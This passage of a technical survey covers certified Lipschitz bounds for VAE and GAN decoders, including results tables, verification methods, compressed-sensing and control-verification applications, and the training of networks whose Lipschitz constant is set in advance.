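| Small VAE | 681 (0.8 s) | 6,300 | 10.3 | 4,070 (5.0 s) | 11,300 | 2.8 |
| Medium VAE | 2,390 (1.2 s) | 1.06 × 10⁶ | 1,024 | 8,280 (6.0 s) | 1.06 × 10⁶ | 134 |
| Big VAE | 6,560 (1.4 s) | 5.71 × 10⁷ | 46,746 | 8,390 (5.4 s) | 1.74 × 10⁷ | 2,228 |
| Convolutional VAE | 875 (1.4 s) | 35,800 | 47.8 | 5,970 (10.3 s) | 61,600 | 10.4 |
| Medium VAE with tanh | 3,550 (2.2 s) | 79,600 | 24.2 | 2,260 (3.9 s) | 297,000 | 133 |
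| Convolutional VAE with tanh | 2,400 (3.0 s) | 77,100 | 37.3 | 5,760 (2.0 s) | 186,000 | 32.5 |
| Fully connected GAN | 1.55 × 10⁷ (0.5 s) | 2.95 × 10⁸ | 53.0 | 1.24 × 10⁷ (1.1 s) | 1.21 × 10⁸ | 10.0 |
| DCGAN | 434,000 (3.5 s) | 2.24 × 10⁷ | 55.3 | 2.11 × 10⁶ (8.2 s) | 4.63 × 10⁷ | 31.2 |

Fast-Lip never took more than 0.1 seconds. ZLip ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, so its times are short too.

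The ratio column gives the average of the ratios for individual boxes, which can differ widely from the ratio of the two average bounds. For the big VAE on MNIST, dividing the average bounds gives about 8,700, but the average ratio is 46,746. The published paper misprints the exponent of ZLip's bound for the big VAE on CIFAR-10. The intended value must be 8.39 × 10³, because dividing Fast-Lip's bound by the average ratio gives about 7,800.

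An average bound also does not certify any particular code, because the bound for that code may be well above the average. A guarantee around one code requires running the method on that code.

### Testing the bounds for vacuity

The range of the outputs in the ℓ1 norm determines whether these bounds are vacuous. Jordan and Dimakis list 784 outputs for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10 in their appendix. If every output lies between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 distance between two images is at most the number of outputs. DCGAN ends in a tanh, which gives outputs between −1 and 1, so its maximum distance is twice as large.

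For a step of 0.05 from the centre of the box, the bound for the small VAE on MNIST allows a total change of 681 × 0.05 = 34, or 0.04 per pixel. For the big VAE, the total is 328, or 0.42 per pixel. For DCGAN, the total is 21,700, about 14 times the largest possible change. The next table gives the average change per output value that each bound allows. A bound is vacuous if this average is above 1, or above 2 for DCGAN.

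| Decoder | MNIST: ZLip | MNIST: Fast-Lip | CIFAR-10: ZLip | CIFAR-10: Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Medium VAE | 0.15 | 68 | 0.13 | 17 |
| Big VAE | 0.42 | 3,640 | 0.14 | 283 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.06 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 1.003 |
| Medium VAE with tanh | 0.23 | 5.1 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| Convolutional VAE with tanh | 0.15 | 4.9 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| Fully connected GAN | 988 | 18,800 | 202 | 1,970 |
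| DCGAN | 28 | 1,430 | 34 | 754 |

ZLip's average bounds are informative for all the VAEs but vacuous for both GANs. Fast-Lip's are informative only for the small VAE. The GAN bounds become informative at much smaller steps, such as those below 0.0036 for DCGAN on MNIST.

A bound can pass this test and still allow too much change. MNIST images are mostly black, and the pixel values of an average digit add up to only about 100, so two digits with no stroke in common differ by about 200. The big VAE's bound of 328 would allow one typical digit to turn into any other, so it is close to useless in practice. The small VAE's bound of 34 rules that out, although 34 pixels could still flip from black to white.

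These totals are for steps from the centre of the box. Two codes at opposite ends can be 0.1 apart, which doubles every figure.

The choice of norm also matters. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the sum of the squared changes is at most the sum of the absolute changes. A total ℓ1 change of 34 therefore implies a Euclidean change of at most √34, or about 5.8. The general inequality between the two norms gives a bound of 34, which is vacuous because two such images are never more than 28 apart.

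### Where the looseness comes from

The table has no lower estimates, so it doesn't show whether a large value comes from a steep generator or a loose bound. Jordan and Dimakis think larger networks have both larger true constants and looser bounds. Running the alternating search from the measurement section within the same boxes would show how much each contributes.

They measured the effect of zonotopes in each pass by replacing them with boxes in one pass at a time. On the big MNIST decoder with a box radius of 0.1, using boxes in the forward pass made the bound 1,358 times larger on average, and using them in the backward pass made it 27 times larger. On the small decoder with a radius of 0.01, the factors were 1.3 and 5.9. The forward pass probably matters more in the first case because its errors grow with depth and make ReLUs appear able to switch when they can't. If the region is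 small and the decoder shallow, few ReLUs have inputs near zero, so few can be misjudged this way.

The method suits decoders because they have few inputs. Varying 784 input coordinates within a box can switch many more ReLUs than varying 20. On an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, ZLip's average bound at radius 0.1 was 93,400, about six times LipSDP's 15,200, although ZLip took 0.9 seconds and LipSDP took 263.

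Shrinking the region also tightens the bound. The certified local bounds of Xu and Sivaranjani, for example, approached the Jacobian norm on small balls. To get a tighter bound on a larger box, one can cut it into pieces, bound each piece, and take the largest result. This bound holds for any two codes in the box because the box is convex and the pieces cover it. But halving the range of each of 20 latent coordinates gives about a million pieces, which would take about ten days at 0.8 seconds each.

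### Linear bounds and branching

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the ReLUs instead of the input box. Its method bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, then substitutes these functions into one another until only known quantities remain. It treats the Jacobian calculation as an extension of the network, so the same procedure bounds both.

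The gain over ZLip's rule for products is easiest to see when y has a lopsided range. Suppose y lies between −0.1 and 1, and a switching ReLU multiplies it by a slope between 0 and 1. At y = −0.1, the product lies between −0.1 and 0. ZLip's band has the same height everywhere, so its interval there has length 1. Shi and colleagues use two lines that need not be parallel, and their interval there is exact, with length 0.1. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. RecurJac, an improved version of Fast-Lip, uses flat lines at −0.1 and 1 in this case.

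When time allows, the method then branches. It uses a score to estimate which ReLU's uncertainty loosens the bound most, then bounds the "on" and "off" cases separately, with that ReLU's slope fixed in each. The larger of the two results is a valid bound for the whole region. The method keeps splitting the case with the loosest bound.

On a small fully connected MNIST classifier, about 50 seconds of branching lowered the average bound from 688 to 397. RecurJac gave 1,091 and the product bound was 3,257. On a convolutional MNIST classifier, a minute of branching only lowered the bound from 5,473 to 5,459. Each split fixes one ReLU as active or inactive, and a convolutional network usually has thousands. Without branching, the method bounded six-layer convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet in 30 and 137 seconds, respectively. The TinyImageNet bound was about 25,000, compared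 with 714,000 using RecurJac's relaxation and 87 million for the product bound.

All of these networks are classifiers, but the method suits decoders in one respect, because it would give each pixel its own bound, which is often more useful than a limit on the total. It measures both inputs and outputs in ℓ∞, and for that pair of norms each row of the Jacobian is a separate problem. A decoder would require solving 784 of these problems for an MNIST digit and 196,608 for a 256 × 256 colour image.

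### Verifying the output directly

A neural network verifier can directly bound a decoder's outputs over a given box of latent codes, without a Lipschitz constant. This bound can be much tighter than a Lipschitz bound if the output changes steeply over short distances. For example, an output that rises by 0.1 at a slope of 1,000 and is flat elsewhere has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 but never varies by more than 0.1. Unlike a Lipschitz bound, however, the direct bound does not shrink for smaller changes to the code within the box.

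Verifiers have improved considerably since ZLip. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN took first place. It combines linear bounds with branching on GPUs and supports convolutions, residual connections and transformers.

One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) contains an image generator that produces pictures of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate matches the request for every input in a region. The generator has only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, so splitting the input region is practical. Halving each range gives 32 pieces.

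*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses a verifier to find safe regions of latent codes. It joins the generator to a check that returns 1 if the output meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't, then propagates a box of codes through both. If the lower bound on the result is 1, every code in the box gives an acceptable output. The method finds a promising box by gradient search and enlarges it as long as the proof succeeds.

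Such proofs guarantee only the property being verified. Two images decoded from the same box may both satisfy it and still look quite different, so the result doesn't replace a bound on how much the image can change.

### Following a line instead of a box

Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds all describe convex sets, which limits their use on larger latent regions. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) considers the path of images that a decoder produces as the latent code moves from one face's code to that of its mirror image. Any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless overlay of the two. A proof that uses such a set must hold for these meaningless images as well as the ones the decoder produces, so it usually fails.

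The verifier ApproxLine follows a single line segment of latent codes through the decoder. Each ReLU layer bends the segment wherever one of the layer's inputs crosses zero, which splits it into shorter straight pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. To limit this growth, ApproxLine encloses some short neighbouring pieces in boxes and tracks the rest exactly. It also records what share of the original segment each piece represents. Adding the shares of the pieces that provably have a property gives a guaranteed lower bound on the fraction of the segment where the property holds.

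Mirman and colleagues use the method to check that a classifier's output stays the same when the angle of a head changes, but it could also measure the decoder's sensitivity to its latent code. The decoder is linear on each exact piece, so its slope there is the length of the output piece divided by the length of the latent piece. If the whole segment is tracked exactly, without boxes, the largest slope is the decoder's Lipschitz constant along the segment and a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant over any region containing the segment.

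*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies classifiers along latent segments. It first retrains the generator slightly so that each latent direction produces a separate kind of change in the image. Each certificate still covers only one direction.

### The largest decoders certified so far

The decoders that Jordan and Dimakis certified in 2021 still appear to be the largest with Lipschitz bounds over a full box of latent codes. The biggest, DCGAN for CIFAR-10, has about 29,000 hidden units if its layers use the usual padding, but its bound is vacuous at radius 0.05. Among the decoders with informative bounds, the convolutional VAE has the most hidden units, about 3,500 in the MNIST version, and the CIFAR-10 VAEs have the most outputs, 3,072. ApproxLine has verified a decoder and classifier with nearly 100,000 neurons, but along a segment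 of codes rather than over a full box.

The decoder of a current image generator is far larger. ZLip's backward pass would start with one generator for each of the 196,608 outputs. At the feature map of 4.2 million activations mentioned earlier, storing the zonotope as a full matrix would take about 3.3 terabytes in single precision, excluding anything added for ReLUs that can switch. Convolutions near the output would leave many of the matrix entries at zero, but an attention layer mixes all positions and makes them nonzero.

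## What a decoder bound guarantees when the latent code is wrong

Latent codes are rarely exact. Software rounds them for storage, encoders estimate them from noisy data, and diffusion models predict them with some error. If a decoder has a certified Lipschitz bound L, an error of length e in the code moves the output by at most Le. All norms in this section are Euclidean. For example, rounding 20 latent coordinates to the nearest hundredth changes each by at most 0.005, so the code moves by at most 0.005 × √20, or about 0.022. With L = 20, the output moves by at most 0.45. Rescaling the latent space changes L and e by inverse factors, so the bound Le stays the same.

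The bound limits the distance between two decoder outputs, not between an output and the true image. Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant L and the latent code is off by a distance e. If the correct code decodes to an image at distance d from the true one, the wrong code decodes to an image within d + Le of the true image. A low reconstruction error d does not make L small. *Ensuring Topological Data-Structure Preservation under Autoencoder Compression due to Latent Space Regularization* (Ramanaik, Suarez Cardona and colleagues, 2023) points out that a decoder's local Lipschitz constant may in general be unbounded. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (Bensalah, Nouy and Soffo, 2025) builds a decoder from polynomials with prescribed limits on both the reconstruction error and the autoencoder's Lipschitz constant.

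### From one code to a distribution of codes

Sometimes the whole distribution of latent codes is slightly wrong, for example because a diffusion model has learned it imperfectly. The Wasserstein-1 distance measures such an error. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a way of drawing a pair of codes (Z, Z′) together so that Z has distribution P and Z′ has distribution Q. The distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average of ‖Z − Z′‖ that any coupling can achieve (strictly the infimum). Write g#P for the push-forward of P, the distribution of outputs when the decoder receives codes from P. Then

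W₁(g#P, g#Q) ≤ L W₁(P, Q).

To prove this, let (Z, Z′) be any coupling of P and Q. Then (g(Z), g(Z′)) is a coupling of the two output distributions, so W₁(g#P, g#Q) is at most the average of ‖g(Z) − g(Z′)‖. By the decoder bound, this is at most L times the average of ‖Z − Z′‖. Choosing couplings for which the average of ‖Z − Z′‖ approaches W₁(P, Q) gives the result.

Suppose Q is P shifted by a vector of length 0.1. Pairing each code with its shifted copy gives an average distance of 0.1, and no coupling gives a smaller average because the means are 0.1 apart. With L = 20, the output distributions are at most 2 apart, so the average of any function of the output with Lipschitz constant K changes by at most 2K. The mean brightness of a 784-pixel image has Lipschitz constant 1/28, so its average over generated images changes by at most 2/28, or about 0.07.

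Individual outputs can change much more. A latent distance of 0.1 could also mean that 99% of the codes are correct and 1% have moved by 10, and that 1% could decode to completely different images. In general, if two output distributions are a distance w apart, their outputs can be coupled so that at most a fraction w/t of the pairs differ by more than t. For w = 2 and t = 10, that is at most 20% of the images.

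Gaussian codes can have any length, so the proof above needs a global constant, which decoders with attention may not have. A bound on a ball is enough if few codes fall outside it. Let p and q be the probabilities that codes from P and Q fall outside the ball, and let D be the largest possible distance between two outputs. Pairs with a code outside the ball add at most D(p + q) to the average, so

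W₁(g#P, g#Q) ≤ L W₁(P, Q) + D(p + q).

For 784 pixels between 0 and 1, D = 28. If each distribution has 0.1% of its codes outside the ball, the extra term is 0.056.

### Proving a property on a grid of codes

A decoder bound can also turn a finite number of checks into a proof about a whole region. Suppose we want to show that every code in a box decodes to an image within distance 5 of a reference image. When z moves, the distance from g(z) to the reference changes by at most L times the distance z moves. If the distance to the reference is 4 at some code, it is therefore at most 5 at every code within 1/L of that one. With L = 20, this radius is 0.05. So if every code in the box is within 0.05 of a grid point, and every grid point decodes to an image at distance at most 4 from the reference, the property holds for the whole box.

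In k dimensions, the centre of a grid cell of width h is h√k/2 from the nearest grid points. For a margin m, the spacing can therefore be at most

h = 2m/(L√k),

and a box with sides of length s needs about (sL√k/2m)ᵏ points. The table gives the counts for a box with sides of length 2 and a margin of 1.

| Decoder bound L | 2 latent dimensions | 10 latent dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 841 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
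| 10³ | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10³⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10⁶⁵ |

At a million decoded codes per second, checking the two-dimensional grid for L = 20 takes less than a millisecond, while checking the ten-dimensional grid takes about 36,000 years. Even the most efficient arrangement of points in ten dimensions would take at least about 130 years. A ball of radius 0.05 has volume 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and the box has volume 1,024, so covering the box requires at least 4 × 10¹⁵ balls, each with one point to check.

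The grid can be coarser where the margin is larger or where a local bound is smaller. This can greatly reduce the number of grid points, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions. Grid checks are practical for two or three latent dimensions but not for the 20 of a small MNIST decoder.

### Recovering an image from a few measurements

In compressed sensing, a similar grid appears only inside a proof, so nobody has to decode its points. The task, which arises in medical scanning, is to reconstruct an image x* with n pixels from m < n measurements, each a weighted sum of the pixels. The measurements are y = Ax* + η, where A is a known m × n matrix and η is noise. Many images fit the same measurements, so recovery needs an assumption about x*. The usual one is sparsity, meaning that x* has few nonzero coefficients in some known basis.

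Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assume instead that x* is close to some output of a generator g with k latent coordinates and Lipschitz constant L. They search for a code ẑ that makes g(ẑ) fit the measurements, by minimising ‖Ag(z) − y‖ over codes of length at most r. If the entries of A are independent Gaussians with variance 1/m, and m is at least of the order of

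k log(Lr/δ),

then, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in m,

‖g(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 min ‖g(z) − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε + 2δ.

Here r is the radius of the latent ball searched, and the minimum is over codes in that ball. The number δ is an extra image error we accept, in the same units as the output. A smaller δ requires more measurements. The last quantity, ε, is the amount by which the search misses the best possible fit.

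The proof starts by covering the latent ball with points so that every code is within δ/L of one of them. This takes at most (4Lr/δ)ᵏ points, and every output is then within δ of the output at one of these points. For any fixed pair of images, the random matrix A roughly preserves the distance between them, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in m. A set of N points has fewer than N² pairs, so m only has to grow like log N, which is at most k log(4Lr/δ). Repeating the argument on finer and finer coverings extends it to the outputs in between. Two outputs with nearly the same measurements are then nearly the same image, up to an error of order δ.

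The required number of measurements depends on L only through a logarithm, so a loose bound on L matters much less here than in the pointwise guarantee. With k = 20, r = 10 and δ = 0.1, k ln(Lr/δ) is 230 for L = 10³ and 368 for L = 10⁶. These are not actual measurement counts, because the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, but making the bound a thousand times looser raises the requirement by only 60%. The same change raises the pointwise bound for a latent error of 0.01 from 10 to 10,000. Since 784-pixel images are never more than 28 apart, a bound of 10,000 is vacuous, though a bound of 10 still excludes some outputs.

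A very large Lipschitz bound can make the guarantee useless even though L appears only inside a logarithm. For the ten residual blocks in the section on layers, the product bound was about 7 × 10⁶⁰. With 4,096 latent coordinates, r = 100 and δ = 1, k ln(Lr/δ) is then about 593,000. Even without the unknown constant, that is three times the number of pixel values in a 256 × 256 colour image, so measuring every pixel would take fewer measurements.

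For ReLU generators with d layers, Bora and colleagues also prove a version without L, r or δ, which needs on the order of kd log n measurements however large the weights are. For general Lipschitz generators, *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) constructs a case that needs at least on the order of k log L measurements, so no theorem with the same assumptions can remove the logarithm. According to *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019), the added error δ is also unavoidable in the general case.

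With a 20-coordinate VAE trained on MNIST digits, the method was about as accurate with 25 measurements as Lasso, a standard method based on sparsity, was with 400. Its error stopped falling beyond 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it at more than 500. The error came mainly from the generator's limited range, and a better bound on L would not reduce that part. The squared error was about 0.009 per pixel at 100 measurements, and it was still 0.005 when the search had access to every pixel.

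The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good code. A user can check for a poor one afterwards, because the final misfit ‖Ag(ẑ) − y‖ is an upper limit on ε. The requirement that A be random is harder to avoid. Bora and colleagues also sharpened low-resolution images, where each measurement is the average of a block of pixels, but warn that the theorem may not apply to such measurements.

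### Using a generator to describe realistic inputs

A generator can also help verify another network. Limits on how much each pixel can change describe noise well, but not a turned head or a change of weather. A set of latent codes can describe such changes, and a verifier can then check the generator and the second network as one combined network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), an early proposal of this kind, defines a classifier's robustness using a generator for each class. It relies on the observation that similar codes usually give similar images. A Lipschitz bound would turn that observation into a guarantee.

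If the generator has Lipschitz bound L and the classifier's scores have bound M, the scores as a function of the latent code have bound LM. By the earlier margin rule, the label cannot change within a latent distance of margin/(√2·LM). This distance is often too small to be useful because both bounds are loose. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) uses randomized smoothing to get a latent radius without either bound. It adds Gaussian noise to the code many times and takes the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote rather than to the original classifier, and it does not limit how much the image changes.

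Mirman and colleagues used their line-following verifier to test a detector of 40 facial attributes, such as baldness, on images from autoencoders with 32 or 64 latent coordinates. They proved that at least 32 attributes stayed the same at every point on the path between a face and its mirror image. When they moved the code to add a mustache, they proved this for 30 attributes. The "no beard" label was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that path. In a comparison on MNIST, two zonotope-based methods proved nothing. A failed proof may be due to either the generator or the detector.

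Verifiers can now handle some full regions of latent codes as well as single lines. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that generators often end in a sigmoid or tanh, which was an obstacle because most verification methods assumed piecewise linear networks. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools in the 2026 verification competition solved all 72 problems in a benchmark that joins a generator of sheared digits to a classifier, proving 64 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 8. On the road-image generator described in the last section, the two best tools solved 20 of 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

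Most of the recent work concerns vehicles and robots that steer by camera. No formula gives the camera's image for each position, so the proof uses a generator in place of the camera. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) encodes driving images with a VAE and verifies a controller over convex regions of the latent space, including regions that represent brightness changes and motion blur.

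The choice of latent variables strongly affects whether such proofs succeed. GANs usually receive a random vector with no physical meaning, and a verifier has to account for its whole range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes this vector, so its decoder produces one image for each physical state. On four control tasks, this made the verified ranges for how well the system met its safety requirement 1.9 to 69 times narrower. However, a decoder with one image per state can't represent changes in lighting at a fixed position.

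Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep a few latent variables but give them physical meanings, such as lighting. They also avoid layer and group normalization, which verifiers bound loosely. Their test case is a car that must brake before an obstacle. They divide the car's starting distances and speeds into a 100 × 100 grid and bound the system's behaviour over each whole cell, so they do not need a single Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between points. For an existing greyscale GAN, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. They decided all 10,000 in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in each of the others. For colour images, they decided 8,175 cells in 550 GPU-hours, using their own generator and a simpler perception network than the benchmark's.

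This gets harder quickly as the number of dimensions grows, as with the grid of codes. On a four-dimensional balancing task, Geng and colleagues left 21.88% of the starting region undecided when they halved every dimension at each split. When they instead split only the dimension that most affected the controller's actions, except in cells that seemed to contain both safe and unsafe states, the undecided share fell to 8.18% in the same computing time.

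These proofs apply to the real vehicle only if the generator matches the vehicle's camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured the match on simulated images but have no formal guarantee of it. In principle, a Lipschitz bound could limit the effect of a mismatch. If every generated image is within e of the camera's image and the controller has Lipschitz bound M, the two braking commands differ by at most Me. But the colour generator had a root-mean-square error of 0.118 per pixel value, or a distance of about 6.5 for a 32 × 32 colour image. The braking command lies between 0 and 1, so even at this typical error the bound is vacuous unless M is below about 0.15.

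## Training a network whose constant is set in advance

The methods so far try to bound a finished network. One can instead choose the bound first and build a network that satisfies it for any weights that training finds. If every layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1, so does the whole network. Brau and colleagues describe composing such layers as by far the most common design.

Multiplying the weights of each of the K linear layers by M^(1/K) raises the product bound to M. For M = 20 and ten layers, the factor is about 1.35. If the activation function scales with its input, as ReLU does, this gives the same set of functions as multiplying the final output by M.

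The application determines the Lipschitz constant M that a decoder can have. If latent errors have length up to 0.1 and the output may move by at most 2, M can be at most 20. Training must also limit the latent scale, or the encoder can offset the limit on M by spreading its codes more widely.

Rescaling a trained network does not give the same result as training it with the right constant. Halving a decoder's output to halve its constant also halves its pixel values. Rescaling a classifier's outputs leaves its labels and certified radii unchanged, but the constant used in training still matters. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) looked for the constant at which a classifier's confidence best matches its accuracy. It was about 32 when they compared networks trained with different constants, but only 1.85 when they rescaled a network trained with constant 1. Their method therefore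 adjusts the constant after every pass through the training data, until further rescaling would not help.

### Keeping a weight matrix at norm 1

Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix W by its largest singular value, so singular values of 2 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.25. Power iteration can slightly underestimate the largest singular value, and a guarantee then needs one of the repairs described in the section on layers. The smaller singular values can also stay far below 1, so a change that passes through many such layers may almost vanish.

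Björck orthonormalization moves all the singular values towards 1 by repeating the step

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

For example, let W have rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Its singular values are 1 and 0.6. One step goes as follows:

1. WᵀW has rows (0.68, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.68).
2. I + ½(I − WᵀW) has rows (1.16, −0.16) and (−0.16, 1.16).
3. The new W has rows (0.104, 0.896) and (0.896, 0.104).

The singular values are now 1 and 0.792. Three more steps raise the smaller one to 0.99996, and W approaches the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, the orthogonal matrix closest to the original W.

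Each Björck step changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. For any σ between 0 and 2, the result is at most 1 in absolute value, so a small error in an earlier spectral normalization does not break the Lipschitz bound if at least one step follows. Stopping early also preserves the bound, since it only leaves some singular values below 1. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* recommends normalizing first, which speeds up convergence, then running a few steps during most of training and more towards the end.

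Brau and colleagues point out that a Björck step is also a gradient step on the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖², where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. Some methods add this penalty to the training loss. Training then balances it against the main objective, so the weights end up only roughly orthogonal and the strict bound is lost.

The Cayley transform produces an orthogonal matrix without iterating. It takes any square matrix B, forms A = B − Bᵀ, and computes

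Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Since Aᵀ = −A, transposing Q exchanges the two factors, and they cancel in QᵀQ. If A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), Q has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. Gradient descent can adjust B freely, and Q stays orthogonal. But Luo and colleagues note that the transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, such as the coordinate swap in the Björck example.

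Decoders usually widen from a short code to a large image, so they also need rectangular matrices. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives a version of the Cayley transform for matrices with more rows than columns. For convolutions, *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) applies the transform to the small matrix at each frequency. The resulting circular convolution is exactly orthogonal if the layer has equal numbers of input and output channels. Each layer must compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

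*LipNeXt* avoids convolutions. It proves that a circular convolution on one channel preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. The network's layers therefore shift some channels by one position and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. Each training step multiplies such a matrix by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. This exponential is orthogonal, so the product stays orthogonal. For the smallest steps, the software replaces the exponential with I + A + A²/2. This raises the singular values by less than one part in a million per step, and a projection after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

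### Why these networks sort instead of using ReLU

*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) defines GroupSort as splitting a layer's values into groups of a fixed size and sorting each group in decreasing order. With groups of two, (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). Unless two values in a group are equal, sorting only reorders the entries of a small change to the input, so the change keeps its length. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative value, so a small change to a negative value is lost.

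In the earlier ReLU network for |x|, the two weight matrices each have norm √2. Normalizing both to norm 1 changes the output to |x|/2, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 1/2, although the bound allows 1. With GroupSort and first-layer weights (1, −1)/√2, the hidden values x/√2 and −x/√2 are sorted into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Output weights (1, −1)/√2 then give |x|.

The loss of sensitivity grows with depth. Suppose half of the ReLUs in each layer are off and a change is spread evenly over all units. Each ReLU layer then shortens the change by a factor of √2, so ten layers shorten it by a factor of 32. A decoder with a product bound of 20 would have a typical sensitivity of about 0.6. Training can reduce this loss, but the learned weights have to compensate for it.

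The same argument applies to gradients during backpropagation. According to *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), an orthogonal layer preserves the length of its input if it has at least as many outputs as inputs, and the length of the gradient if it has at most as many, so a square layer preserves both. A deep network of square orthogonal layers and GroupSort can therefore reach its allowed Lipschitz constant while its early layers still receive a strong training signal.

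If a decoder's layers are exactly orthogonal and never narrow, its Jacobian before any final sigmoid satisfies JᵀJ = M²I at almost every code. The bound M is then exact, but the decoder is equally sensitive to every latent direction. It can respond more strongly to some directions than to others only if some layers narrow or have some singular values below 1.

ReLU also works in certain residual layers. The function x − 2·relu(x) equals −|x|, so it has constant 1 and preserves the length of small changes. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) studies how well networks of such layers can approximate functions with constant 1. (The section on what a small constant costs covers the loss of expressive power.)

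### The largest networks with a built-in bound

The most developed networks of this kind are image classifiers. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose label provably stays the same within a given radius. The table uses a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which allows an average change of less than one grey level per value in a CIFAR image of 3,072 values. BRONet is a convolutional design from 2025, and *LipNeXt* dates from 2026.

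| Data set | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% |
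| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, with generated training images | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Enlarging these networks improves certified accuracy only up to a point. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher, although BRONet benefited from extra training images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

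All of these figures are for classifiers, which reduce an image to a short list of scores. They don't show that a decoder of the same size could produce good images. Of the networks Brau and colleagues mention, the most similar to decoders are Lipschitz-bounded segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel and so have outputs as large as an image. Barrett and colleagues applied the approach to VAEs, as the next section describes.

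Some of the designs would need changes before they could serve as decoders. LipNeXt's training method handles only square matrices, and its network ends by pooling each channel into one number, whereas a decoder has to expand its input. Upsampling by repeating each value in a 2 × 2 block has a constant of 2, but dividing the result by 2 restores a constant of 1.

The guarantee still has a gap because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) presents cases where a certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic fails for the network as it runs. An attacker who controls the weights can produce such cases for ordinary test images. To address this, Murray keeps the constant for the network in exact arithmetic and bounds the rounding error separately. If rounding moves any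 decoder output in the region by at most η, the computed outputs at z and z′ differ by at most M‖z − z′‖ + 2η.

### Penalties that lower measured sensitivity

Most image decoders contain ordinary normalization and attention layers, which these designs exclude. Developers can still add a penalty for steep responses to the training loss. This penalty lowers the decoder's sensitivity at the codes and directions used in training, but it gives no upper bound at others.

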